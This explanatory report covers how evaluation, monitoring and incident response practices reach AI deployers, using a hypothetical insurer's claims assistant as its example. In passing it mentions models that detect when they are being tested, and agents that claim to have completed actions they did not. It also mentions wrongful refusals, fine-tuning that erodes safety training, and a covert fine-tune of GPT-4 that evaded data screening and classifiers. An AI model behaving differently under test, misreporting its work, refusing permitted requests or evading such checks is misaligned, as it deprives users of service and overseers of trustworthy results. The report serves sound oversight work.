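# How safety practices spread from frontier developers to downstream AI deployers

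## What are the safety practices, and who is meant to adopt them?

An AI model usually passes through several organisations between the company that trains it and the person who reads its answers. The few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called frontier developers. They produce foundation models, which learn from broad data and which other people can adapt to many tasks. Over the past few years, these companies have developed routines for testing their models, monitoring them in use and dealing with failures.

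Far more organisations use AI models than make them. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). In the October figures, the share was 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that most firms are not using AI very intensively or at all. Still, a single developer can have many large customers, and Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing counts 11,900 that spend more than $100,000 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

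### From frontier developer to end user

Suppose a home insurer with 400 employees wants a chat assistant for its policyholders. A frontier developer trains the model and sells access to it, either directly or through a cloud host such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Azure. A software firm buys that access and fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, in this case old insurance conversations. The firm then writes standing instructions for the model and connects it to a document search. The insurer licenses the finished assistant, links it to its own policy records and allows it to open claims. The end user is a policyholder with a flooded kitchen who types in a question.

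The software firm is a downstream developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses that term for any actor that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a foundation model that somebody else developed. It counts scaffolding as a modification. Scaffolding is code around the model that structures its work, for instance so that the model can operate as an agent. The insurer is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers. One company can be both, as the insurer would be if its own programmers had built the assistant.

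Accounts of this chain can easily overlook deployers. The overview by Williams and colleagues lists cloud providers, data providers, model developers, hosting services, downstream developers and app stores separately, but groups finance companies, people chatting with a bot and medical patients together as "users". Their analysis leaves out businesses that use a model without modifying it, which is reasonable for a paper about modifications. But an insurer that modifies nothing still chooses the assistant's task, the customers it serves, the records it can read and the actions it can take, and much of what can go wrong follows from those choices.

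### Evaluation, monitoring and incident response

Evaluation means systematically testing a model or system to find how often and how badly it fails. A frontier developer does this with large question sets and with outside experts who try to provoke harmful output. Our insurer could do it with 300 past customer questions and their correct answers, counting the errors and separating those that would lose somebody a valid claim from those that merely sound clumsy. Local evaluation is this kind of testing, done by a deployer on its own data, tasks and users. A good result can go out of date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many applications run on models maintained by a third party, so the model can change after the test without the system's owner having any say. The 2026 paper contrasts this with older safety engineering, which could freeze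 a design once it had passed.

Monitoring means recording and checking what an AI system does while it is in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it more broadly as any type of measurement once a system is in at least partial working operation. Its concerns range from whether the system still functions as intended to whether it complies with the law and withstands attack. The insurer might keep logs of every conversation, have a claims handler read a sample each week, and look for strangers trying to extract other people's records. Rao and colleagues argue that tests before release cannot replace monitoring, because they mostly take place in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models have been able to detect that they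 are being tested.

Incident response covers detecting, containing, repairing and learning from a harmful failure. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells forty customers that their policy excludes burst pipes. Somebody has to notice, restrict the assistant or switch it off, find the customers and correct the answer, work out the cause, and add the case to the test set. Logs help those customers only if somebody is responsible for acting on them. At the workshops behind the report from Rao and colleagues, one participant said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor detects an anomaly.

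Frontier developers began putting these practices into writing in September 2023, when the first of them published safety policies describing how they would test their models for severe risks and respond to any they found. Sixteen companies promised such a policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger safeguards, and nine specify when they will run evaluations.

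The other two practices are less developed, at least in published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI's policy commits to logging all agent actions in a database that nobody can edit, but scored the policy only 10% for how it incorporates new kinds of risk discovered after release. On incident response, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that Cohere, a Canadian developer, has a plan but gives no operational details, while G42, based in Abu Dhabi, lists writing a plan among its governance board's duties. Companies may do more or less than their policies describe, but a deployer that wanted to copy frontier developers' incident response would find little published detail to follow.

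### What only the top can do, and what only the deployer can do

Some of this work clearly belongs with the developer. The most common thresholds in the safety policies concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. To test for help with biological weapons, developers work with biologists, compare a model's answers with those of experts, and run trials that measure how much access to the model helps a novice. The insurer has no biologists and no reason to hire any. If a model can help a beginner make a pathogen, it can do so for the customers of every company that offers open-ended access to it, so one careful test by the developer serves all of them. The developer is also the only one that can withhold the model or guard its parameters against theft.

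The frontier developer can't check whether an insurer's assistant misreads the flood clause in the insurer's 2019 contracts, because it has never seen those contracts. It also doesn't know that half of the customers who ask about them are upset and in a hurry.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), by three safety engineers at the University of York, distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Upstream safety concerns a model's general capabilities. Downstream safety concerns a system in its context of use, which is how engineers have long assessed aircraft and medical pumps. A humanoid robot in a care home, for example, works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a reliable way to disable the robot before they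 approach. The paper also describes the difficulty of certifying a part with no particular use in mind. One author advised on an electric motor for cars that might sit at each wheel or only on the rear axle. Analysing every possible arrangement proved harder than analysing one real design, and the problem is far worse for a foundation model.

*AI Safety* (2026) makes a related distinction between model-level failures, which concern how a model interprets and pursues a goal, and weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight through which the model acts. A tendency to agree with whatever a customer asserts is a model-level failure. Letting the model change a customer's bank details without a second check is a weakness in the insurer's set-up, which further training of the model would not remove.

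How much of safety lies on the deployment side is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions cannot be asked about a model alone. For example, the text of a phishing email is ordinary and the malicious part is the linked page, which the model never receives, so stopping a model from writing phishing emails would mean stopping it from writing emails. Their exceptions include sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias, which are most of what an insurer has to worry about. The defences they favour, such as email scanners, also operate where an attack arrives, which may be outside the organisation that runs the model. A reply, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*,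 argues that some measures work best at the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way don't help. That seems right, but it is hard to decide where each measure belongs.

Nobody clearly covers the steps between the foundation model and the finished application. Current tests look at one or the other and miss the components in between and the way they interact, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026). The software firm's fine-tuning is one of these steps. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement, carry a similar risk, since their safety properties do not automatically carry over to modified versions,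 according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). In the insurer's case, the frontier developer may not know what the fine-tuning did, the software firm may not have checked, and the insurer may not know that the model was fine-tuned.

### Where should the effort go?

One school of thought holds that much safety work has to happen inside deploying organisations, which lack the people to do it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who argues that statements about the safety of software mean nothing apart from the setting in which it operates. Developers also often cannot see how their models are used. Rao and colleagues quote a 2024 index of developers' transparency, which found that a developer does not know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors that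 use and passes the information on, and privacy commitments to business customers may prevent deployers from doing so. Deployers also have a good deal at stake. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic warns in its own filing that it remains unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation deploying it, and that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace.

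Qualified people are also in short supply. Rao and colleagues list hiring and training qualified experts among the barriers to every kind of monitoring they examined. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws on earlier surveys to describe an evaluation community that is fragmented and concentrated in well-resourced places. That paper is about outside evaluators, not deployers, but a deployer such as a regional insurer probably doesn't have better access to experts than specialist evaluators do.

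Others think most of the risk is best reduced upstream. Williams and colleagues call upstream developers a sensible place for regulators to start, since they are generally well-resourced and can take effective measures. Downstream developers are numerous and varied, and often lack the access to a model that they would need to find a fault in it. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models alone grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Persuading a dozen companies to build in a protection is easier than teaching tens of thousands to add it, and the protection then covers careless deployers too. Upstream developers are also best placed to test for the gravest harms, such as help with weapons. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes a method for testing finished applications, but cautions that such work may shift the burden away from frontier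 developers, whose own tests it should complement and not replace.

Williams and colleagues make points that support both sides. They expect rules for upstream developers to be necessary, and they report that verifiable cases of concrete harm from downstream developers are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. But they also think upstream developers are unlikely to foresee every modification or to have the sector knowledge to adapt a model to each use.

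The two camps disagree less than they seem to about where the hazards arise. Few people want insurers to test for pathogens or believe that a developer in San Francisco can check a flood clause. The main disagreement is about whether deployers can learn to do local evaluation. If a 400-person insurer can learn it in a few months with some outside help, then it makes sense to fund training and staff for deployers. If the usual result is paper adoption, meaning a policy document with no practice behind it, the same money would do more good spent on default protections, which are safeguards that work unless somebody switches them off.

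There is little direct evidence on that point. The studies of deployers are few and recent, and most are surveys in which managers report that their company has a process, without anyone verifying the answers. The study by Rao and colleagues is among the more careful. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in spring 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It is a good record of what the participants find difficult, but it does not measure how many deployers monitor their systems or whether those that do have fewer accidents.

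Other fields have studied how practices spread for longer. Management researchers have given some firms months of coaching, left comparable firms alone, and measured the difference. Medicine has decades of trials on how to get doctors to follow guidelines they already accept. Cybersecurity faces a similar problem to AI deployment, since software makers publish fixes that thousands of organisations then have to install, and outsiders can often observe who has. None of these fields is a perfect match. A clinical guideline may stand for years, while the model under the insurer's assistant can change from one quarter to the next, so a practice that takes three years to settle in may arrive too late to be useful.

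## What work do evaluation, monitoring and incident response ask of a deployer?

This example uses a hypothetical smaller insurer with 200 staff, whose claims assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month. A contractor built the assistant around a model that the insurer rents from a frontier developer. The insurer can send text to the model and read its replies, but cannot inspect or alter it. When policyholders describe a loss, the assistant looks up their policy, tells them whether it seems to cover the damage, and opens a claim. The insurer employs experienced claims handlers, five IT staff and a compliance officer, none of whom has tested a language model before. The minutes and hours below are also assumptions, which readers can replace with real figures.

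### Evaluation

The work starts with a list of possible failures, which takes claims experience but no programming. For an insurer's assistant, the worst failure is probably telling a customer that their policy excludes a loss it covers, because the customer may drop a valid claim and never learn of the mistake. Promising cover that doesn't exist is also bad, since the insurer may have to honour the promise or fight about it. So is showing one customer another's records. Each kind of failure needs its own count, because an average score can hide one seriously harmful answer among a hundred polite ones.

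The insurer next needs test cases, each pairing a realistic customer message with the correct answer and the clause that supports it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, and the insurer's complaint files are an obvious source. The guide says teams often delay this step because they think they need hundreds of cases. In a good case, two experts working separately would reach the same verdict. This can be hard in insurance, where two handlers may disagree over whether a pipe that dripped for three weeks counts as a "sudden" escape of water. If they do, the insurer should settle the correct answer before blaming the model.

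The test cases also have to check for both wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance. If they check only for wrongful refusals, whoever adjusts the assistant will drift towards one that complies with every request. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in its own chatbot. Its staff had to test both questions that needed a search and questions that didn't, and finding the balance took many rounds.

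Some of the grading is mechanical. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent reports from the final state of the system, because a booking agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. For the insurer, a short script can check that the claim is in the claims system. Judging whether an explanation would mislead a worried customer is harder. A claims handler can do it, or a second language model can grade the answers against written criteria, provided that handlers regularly compare its grades with their own.

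Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on one benchmark, partly because the grading software marked 96.12 wrong when the expected answer was 96.124991. After staff fixed the faults and loosened the constraints on the model, the model scored 95%. Someone at the insurer therefore has to read the transcripts behind the scores.

Suppose the insurer runs 300 test conversations and finds no wrongful refusals. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − p)^300, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. So at the usual 95% confidence, the insurer can rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper bound at roughly 3/n after n tests with no failures.

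If the upper bound on an assistant's wrongful refusal rate is 1%, it could wrongly refuse up to 100 of 10,000 conversations a month. Lowering the bound to 0.1%, or 10 a month, takes about 3,000 tests with no wrongful refusals. A starter set of 50 such tests leaves it at 6%, or 600 a month. Starting with 50 is still reasonable, because early in development each change tends to have a large effect that a small set can reveal. But a set big enough to improve an assistant may be far too small to show that it is safe to release.

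Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that the test messages resemble what customers send and that the graders catch every failure. Handlers tend to write tidy questions, while a policyholder may type half a sentence on a phone and attach a blurred photograph. Old conversations with the names removed are a better source of test messages. A single failure in the 300 raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

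An assistant can also answer the same question differently on different days. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, and so succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. If the insurer's assistant answers a question about storm damage correctly 99% of the time, and 100 customers ask it after a gale, the chance that all of them get the right answer is about 37%. A deployer therefore learns more by running each important case several times than by running it once.

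The insurer could sensibly base the error rate it accepts on how often its own handlers make the same mistake, but few firms have measured that. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 teams that run AI agents and a survey of the people behind 86 deployed systems. Even teams that had an older process found it difficult to compare with their agents, because that process usually mixed staff, old software and documents.

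The insurer can also narrow the assistant's job so that it needs less evidence that the assistant works. If the assistant may confirm cover but must pass every apparent exclusion to a handler, a wrongful refusal can reach a customer only if the handler agrees with it. Pan and colleagues found that teams set similar limits by keeping agents read-only, fixing the order of steps, or requiring a person's approval at critical points. This is often the better choice for a small organisation, though staff must still do some of the work that the assistant was meant to save them.

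The insurer has to rerun its test cases whenever the developer replaces the model. Anthropic reports that teams with a test set can upgrade in days, while others face weeks of testing. The claim is plausible, though Anthropic sells the upgrades and gives no measured comparison. Pan and colleagues heard from teams whose agents broke when a newer model arrived, and some of these teams ran the old model alongside the new one. The insurer also needs to retest after its own edits, because results can be highly sensitive to small differences in prompting, according to the research reviewed in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

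A retest can show more failures by chance. Suppose the old version failed 6 of the 300 cases and the new one fails 12. If the two versions were equally reliable and their failures independent, a split at least that bad for the new one would occur about one time in eight. Because the totals are weak evidence, a handler should read the cases whose verdict changed. If eight of them involve the same exclusion, the insurer has found a real fault.

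A small organisation usually gets stuck on producing the correct answers for its test cases. If each case takes 15 minutes to write and a second handler 5 minutes to check, 300 cases take 100 hours from the insurer's most experienced people, whom it also needs after a storm. Three thousand would take 1,000 hours. Pan and colleagues found teams in regulated fields spending months on collecting and labelling data. The insurer also can't simply wait for real outcomes to supply the answers. One team in the study, which ran an agent for medical insurance approvals, learned of errors only through delayed consequences such as financial losses or late approvals for patients.

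### Monitoring

Monitoring depends on a record of what happened. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, lists twelve fields to log. The insurer can begin with the time, a session number, the customer's message, the assistant's full reply, the model version, the documents the assistant retrieved and every action it took in another system. The insurer should also log the standing instructions, since staff will edit them. It needs to save the full reply because the model may answer differently if the customer's message is re-run later.

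This is ordinary work for an IT department, with two complications. The record may be split between the contractor, the cloud host and the insurer's own claims system, and someone has to combine the parts. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging among the barriers to monitoring. The conversations also contain bank details and medical facts, so the compliance officer has to decide who may read them and how long to keep them. CoSAI recommends deciding this while designing the system, when it is cheaper. Ziosi and colleagues find that organisations collect logs and user feedback from applications inconsistently, and that the privacy questions remain unresolved.

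Nobody can read 10,000 conversations a month, so software has to select some for people to review. It might flag a conversation when a customer writes "that can't be right", when the assistant opens records for two policyholders in one session, or when a safety classifier, a separate model that looks for harmful text, scores the reply as risky.

Suppose the assistant causes five real incidents in 10,000 conversations a month, or one in 2,000. A 300-case test would miss a problem that rare about six times out of seven, so the insurer could easily have launched with a perfect score. Suppose also that the flag catches 80% of real incidents and wrongly flags 1% of all other conversations. Each month it will catch four of the five incidents and wrongly flag about 100 conversations. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 104 alerts will take about 17 hours.

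Incidents are rare (they have a low base rate), so even a small error rate on harmless conversations produces far more false alerts than real ones. A more sensitive filter makes this worse. If the insurer loosened the flag until it caught all five incidents but wrongly flagged 5% of the other conversations, the reviewer would face about 505 alerts and 84 hours of work, which is 67 more hours to catch one more incident.

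Cutting false alarms helps more. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the reviewer would see about 14 alerts a month and need a little over two hours. A junior clerk could reduce the reviewer's work by first discarding the obvious mistakes, at a minute each. The reviewer's attention will probably also slip. Anthropic lists reviewer fatigue among the weaknesses of reading transcripts by hand, and a person who has just dismissed 25 alerts in a row may not read the next one closely.

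The insurer cannot learn from flagged conversations what the flags miss, so somebody should also read conversations picked at random. Pan and colleagues describe teams that have a model score its confidence in each response, send the doubtful ones to experts, and sample some of the confident ones. A random sample of 100 conversations a month is nearly useless for catching rare harm, since it has about a 1% chance of containing the fifth incident. But it has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of a mistake that occurs in 3% of conversations. At five minutes per conversation, reading the sample takes about eight more hours a month.

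Simple counts may be the most useful form of monitoring for the effort involved. Say 500 customers a month ask about water damage and the assistant normally tells 20% of them that they aren't covered. If that rises to 30% after a model update, the insurer can tell that something has changed without anyone reading a conversation. The insurer needs to know the normal figure beforehand and to have decided what change should prompt action. Participants in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues called for such thresholds. They also complained that customer surveys tend to go unanswered or to draw answers only from unhappy people. Surveys are even less likely to reveal wrongful refusals, because a customer who believes the refusal has no reason to be unhappy with the assistant.

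Small organisations tend to get stuck on reviewing the logs. Logging software is a one-off purchase and IT project, but 25 hours of review recur every month and fall to people with other jobs. The insurer also has little way of knowing whether it is doing enough. Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and often no reliable set of correct answers to compare live output with. Their six kinds of monitoring cover function, security, legal compliance, infrastructure, human use and effects on society. A firm of 200 will probably manage three of the six and should choose them deliberately.

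### Incident response

Advice on AI incidents often comes from cybersecurity, where incidents typically involve an attacker, but the insurer's incidents usually won't. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI failures between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. The true share of attacks is probably higher now, because the sample predates today's chatbots and successful attacks are less likely than public blunders to reach the newspapers. Still, an insurer that plans only for attacks will be unprepared for the incidents it is most likely to face.

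Preparing for an incident mostly means deciding who may do what. Because finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, Brennen recommends that every system have a plan before launch for containing it in the short term. CoSAI suggests making an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, having an engineer do it, and consulting lawyers. At the insurer, the commander might be the head of claims, who would need a deputy because the assistant also runs at night and on weekends. Both would need to know how to turn it off.

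Suppose the developer retires a model version and the insurer's assistant moves to its successor. Within two days, a handler has taken three calls from people whom the assistant wrongly told that their policies exclude storm damage to garden walls. Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, which the US state's data governance office wrote for its agencies, gives a timetable that the insurer could use. Within an hour, the handler tells the system's owner, who stops the assistant if it is causing material harm and can be stopped, grades the severity, and makes sure nobody deletes anything. Within four hours, a small team works out how many people the fault has affected and contains the fault.

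The later deadlines are longer. Affected people should be told within 48 hours. The team has five working days to investigate, ten to correct the errors and reverse any decisions that followed from them, and twenty to hold a review. Five days is less than the weeks Brennen allows for finding a cause. With a rented model, the insurer may never find the cause, because the change that produced the error happened inside another company's system. It can still establish when the wrong answers began, which customers received them and how to stop them. Those customers need little more than that information.

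The insurer has several ways to contain an incident short of switching everything off, and they come from work on frontier developers. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed one of the early frameworks for responding to dangers that emerge after a model's release, with four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists the possible corrections: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities or features, restricting what people may use it for, and shutting it down.

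The insurer can use all five measures. It can block a user who is probing for other people's records, or cap the number of conversations. It can remove the assistant's power to open claims, or stop it discussing storm damage and send those customers to a handler. It can also shut the assistant down. Restricting the topic is enough in the garden walls case. CoSAI adds measures that suit this kind of system, such as removing a suspect document from the assistant's search. It also advises copying the evidence before changing anything, since a reset can destroy the only record of what went wrong.

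If an update causes problems, Virginia ODGA recommends returning to a previously validated version. An insurer that rents a model can do this only while the developer still offers the old version. Tech Policy Press (2024) points out that a developer has little or no ability to apply these corrections to an open-weight model. A deployer that runs its own copy can keep the old version indefinitely and switch it off at any time, but it will have to manage without the developer's help.

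The insurer should work out beforehand how much staff time a full shutdown would require. If a person needs six minutes for a conversation that the assistant now handles, 10,000 conversations a month would take 1,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. An insurer that has moved those people to other work can't really switch the assistant off, even if its plan includes a full shutdown.

Recovery relies on both evaluation and monitoring. Staff search the logs for every conversation about storm damage since Tuesday and write to the customers who got the wrong answer. They add the garden wall question to the test set, run the whole set again, and reopen the topic gradually while reading more conversations than usual. CoSAI recommends a review within one to two weeks that looks for weaknesses in the system rather than someone to blame, and that gives each improvement an owner. Without complete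 logs, most of this is impossible, and the insurer could only issue a general apology that the affected customers might not see.

The main change since 2023 is in who the guidance is for. O'Brien and colleagues wrote for companies that can correct a model for all its customers at once. CoSAI keeps much the same stages but makes providers responsible for the model's robustness, safety training and infrastructure, and the organisations using it responsible for prompts, filtering, compliance and incident detection. A fault in the model involves both sides, because the insurer sees the wrong answers but only the developer can repair their cause. The newest official advice, NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), is joint guidance from the cyber agencies of five countries. It addresses organisations that deploy and operate agents as well as those that build them, but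 its subject is cyber security, so a wrong answer about a garden wall would largely fall outside it.

The Virginia template is the most useful of these documents for this insurer because it treats an inaccurate result as an incident and sets a deadline for each step. But it calls for more staff than the insurer has. It lists eight roles, including an AI engineer or data scientist, and some of the others belong to state offices that serve every agency. CoSAI's response team includes engineers with model expertise, data scientists and security analysts who know AI. A private firm of 200 people can't call on state offices, so it needs a contractor on retainer or a clause in its supplier's contract that provides this expertise. These frameworks are also based on expert judgement, and they don't include measurements showing that organisations which follow them recover faster or harm fewer people.

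The main difficulty in incident response is usually authority. A deployer can write a plan in an afternoon from a template, but the commander it names may never have been told that they can shut down a service the sales department depends on. Rehearsal reveals this with little effort. Brennen describes role-play exercises that take 60 minutes, and CoSAI recommends discussion exercises every quarter.

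### Cost and staffing

The total is modest, at just under 600 hours a year, or roughly a third of one full-time job. Grading 300 cases at five minutes each takes 25 hours, so four retests a year take 100. Reviewing alerts and the random sample takes about 310 hours a year, and four exercises with six people take 24. Handling the four incidents that the flag catches each month takes about 145 hours a year, at three hours per incident. The total excludes the 100 hours of writing the first test cases, the work of setting up the logs, and any serious incident.

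The total depends heavily on the standard the insurer sets for itself. If it requires the 0.1% bound and grades 3,000 cases by hand at every retest, evaluation alone takes 1,000 hours a year and the whole programme takes nearly a full-time post. Using a model for the first round of grading would cut this considerably, but handlers would have to keep checking its work.

Skills are a bigger obstacle than staff time, because no single employee has all of them. The claims handlers know the right answers, the IT staff can reach the logs, and the compliance officer knows what the insurer must tell its customers. Someone has to understand enough of all three areas to notice when a clean test result means very little. The insurer can buy software for testing and logging. Anthropic lists several commercial and free products, but warns that they are only as good as the test cases run through them.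 The table lists the work left to the insurer's own staff.

| Practice | Skills needed | Recurring cost for the insurer | What it can buy in | What it has to do itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Claims judgement, simple scripting, basic statistics | 25 hours per retest, about 100 hours a year; about 1,000 for a 0.1% bound | Testing software, a contractor to set it up, model-based grading | Choose the failures that matter, settle the correct answers, set the threshold |
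| Monitoring | Log management, privacy law, patient reading by people who know claims | About 26 hours a month, plus software and storage | Logging tools, classifiers, a first pass through the alerts | Judge the doubtful cases, decide what change in the counts calls for action |
| Incident response | Authority to stop the service, log searching, customer communication, legal advice | About 24 hours of exercises and 145 hours of small incidents a year; far more after a serious one | Plan templates, outside lawyers and investigators, someone to run the exercises | Decide when to switch off, keep staff who can take over, put things right with customers |

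## What do frontier developers pass on to deployers?

An insurer that rents a model also gets some of the safety work its developer has already done. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) lists what a developer should supply with a rented model: safety features in the model and its service, documentation, terms of use, monitoring after release, and notice of serious incidents. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies and universities, and its guidance is voluntary. Developers also publish testing tools and place engineers with some customers. With monitoring grouped under safety features, there are six channels, and they differ a good deal in how much work they leave to the insurer.

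### Protection in the model and its service

During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent, and these refusals carry over into every product that runs on the model. The developer or a cloud host also runs safety classifiers and other checks on the text that goes in and out. OpenAI runs checks on its own models, including those that customers have fine-tuned, according to the *Safety checks* page of its developer documentation as of June 2026.

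The insurer gets these protections by default, without asking and perhaps without knowing, so they probably reach more deployers than anything else a developer passes on. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 17 used closed models, which customers normally access through a service that the developer or a cloud host runs.

The developers' published safety policies are mostly about catastrophes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for kinds of risk they had not already listed. A policy's low score doesn't show that the model's refusals work badly, but a programme that concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks is unlikely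 to reveal that an insurer's assistant misquotes flood cover.

Default protections also cause errors that the insurer has to handle. For example, a classifier might block a policyholder's report of a garage fire because it lists the pesticides and pool chemicals that burned. The customer then needs another way to reach a claims handler.

### How fine-tuning weakens safety training

Suppose the insurer's contractor fine-tunes the model on 5,000 old claims conversations. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to bring its replies closer to the examples. Few of those examples contain a request the model should refuse, so the training does little to preserve its refusals. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, cites evidence that safe behaviour depends on a small part of a model's parameters and that training on a broad task overwrites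 that part.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on public sets of harmless questions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful replies on average. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council tested how repeatable such findings are. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on two harmless data sets, five times each, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. They then gave the copies 440 harmful requests, ranging from help with crimes to unqualified medical, financial and legal advice. In all four combinations of model and data, the fine-tuned copies complied with substantially more requests than the original models.

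Chance also affected the results. After four passes through one data set, the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests in one run and 82% in another, although only the random seed differed. When the team fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, the model lost far less of its safety. New content therefore seems to cause most of the loss, and an insurer's old claims conversations are probably new to any model. Fraser and colleagues think that most well-intentioned developers don't know they are releasing a less safe model.

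The same group's newest measurements are less alarming. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless data sets. They tracked accuracy as well as safety because developers tend to keep the most accurate version. Safety usually fell during the first pass or two through the data and then recovered. By the end, the two models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as at the start, the one with 4 billion was safer, and only the one with 1 billion was more harmful on average.

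Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice or yes/no questions sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single character. Llama Guard, the Meta safety classifier they used to score replies, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. They also found that scoring whether a model complies with a harmful request gave different results from scoring whether its reply is harmful.

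Other results from 2026 are mixed. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning can substantially disrupt refusals, and some of its tests used only 100 examples. Those tests changed all of a model's parameters, whereas the Canadian group trained a small add-on, which may explain part of the difference. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) looked at models that developers had fine-tuned for medicine. Three had become less safe, one had become safer, and in a fifth family the effect depended on the model's size.

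The damage is real, but nobody can yet predict it for a particular model and data set. So a contractor that fine-tunes a model has to test it before and after with more than one set of harmful requests, and the insurer has to ask for the results. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 avoided the problem by not fine-tuning, but for other reasons. Teams complained that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and that they have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changes.

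Some hosts test fine-tuned models themselves. As of March 2025, Microsoft's documentation described a process that screens the customer's training data, stops the job if it finds content above a set level of harm, and tests the finished model for harmful replies before the customer can deploy it. This adds a default protection at the point where fine-tuning may have weakened the model's refusals. A determined attacker can get past such checks. Williams and colleagues cite researchers who covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, despite inspection of the training data and classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs.

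The checks can also reject models from honest users. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that a model failed OpenAI's safety tests even though an earlier model trained with the same data and settings had passed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

### Tools and documents

Developers and governments give away software for testing models and screening text. Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, runs sets of test cases and scores the answers. Anthropic's Petri uses one model to probe another through long simulated conversations. Llama Guard classifies messages and replies as safe or unsafe, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard checks text against a policy the user writes.

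These tools come without the content that an insurer needs. Inspect could run the 300 claims cases, but somebody has to write them. gpt-oss-safeguard could look for replies that promise cover too freely, but somebody first has to define "too freely". Interpreting the results also takes experience. Researchers who study safety measurement for a living found, by reading the replies, that Llama Guard was marking single letters as unsafe.

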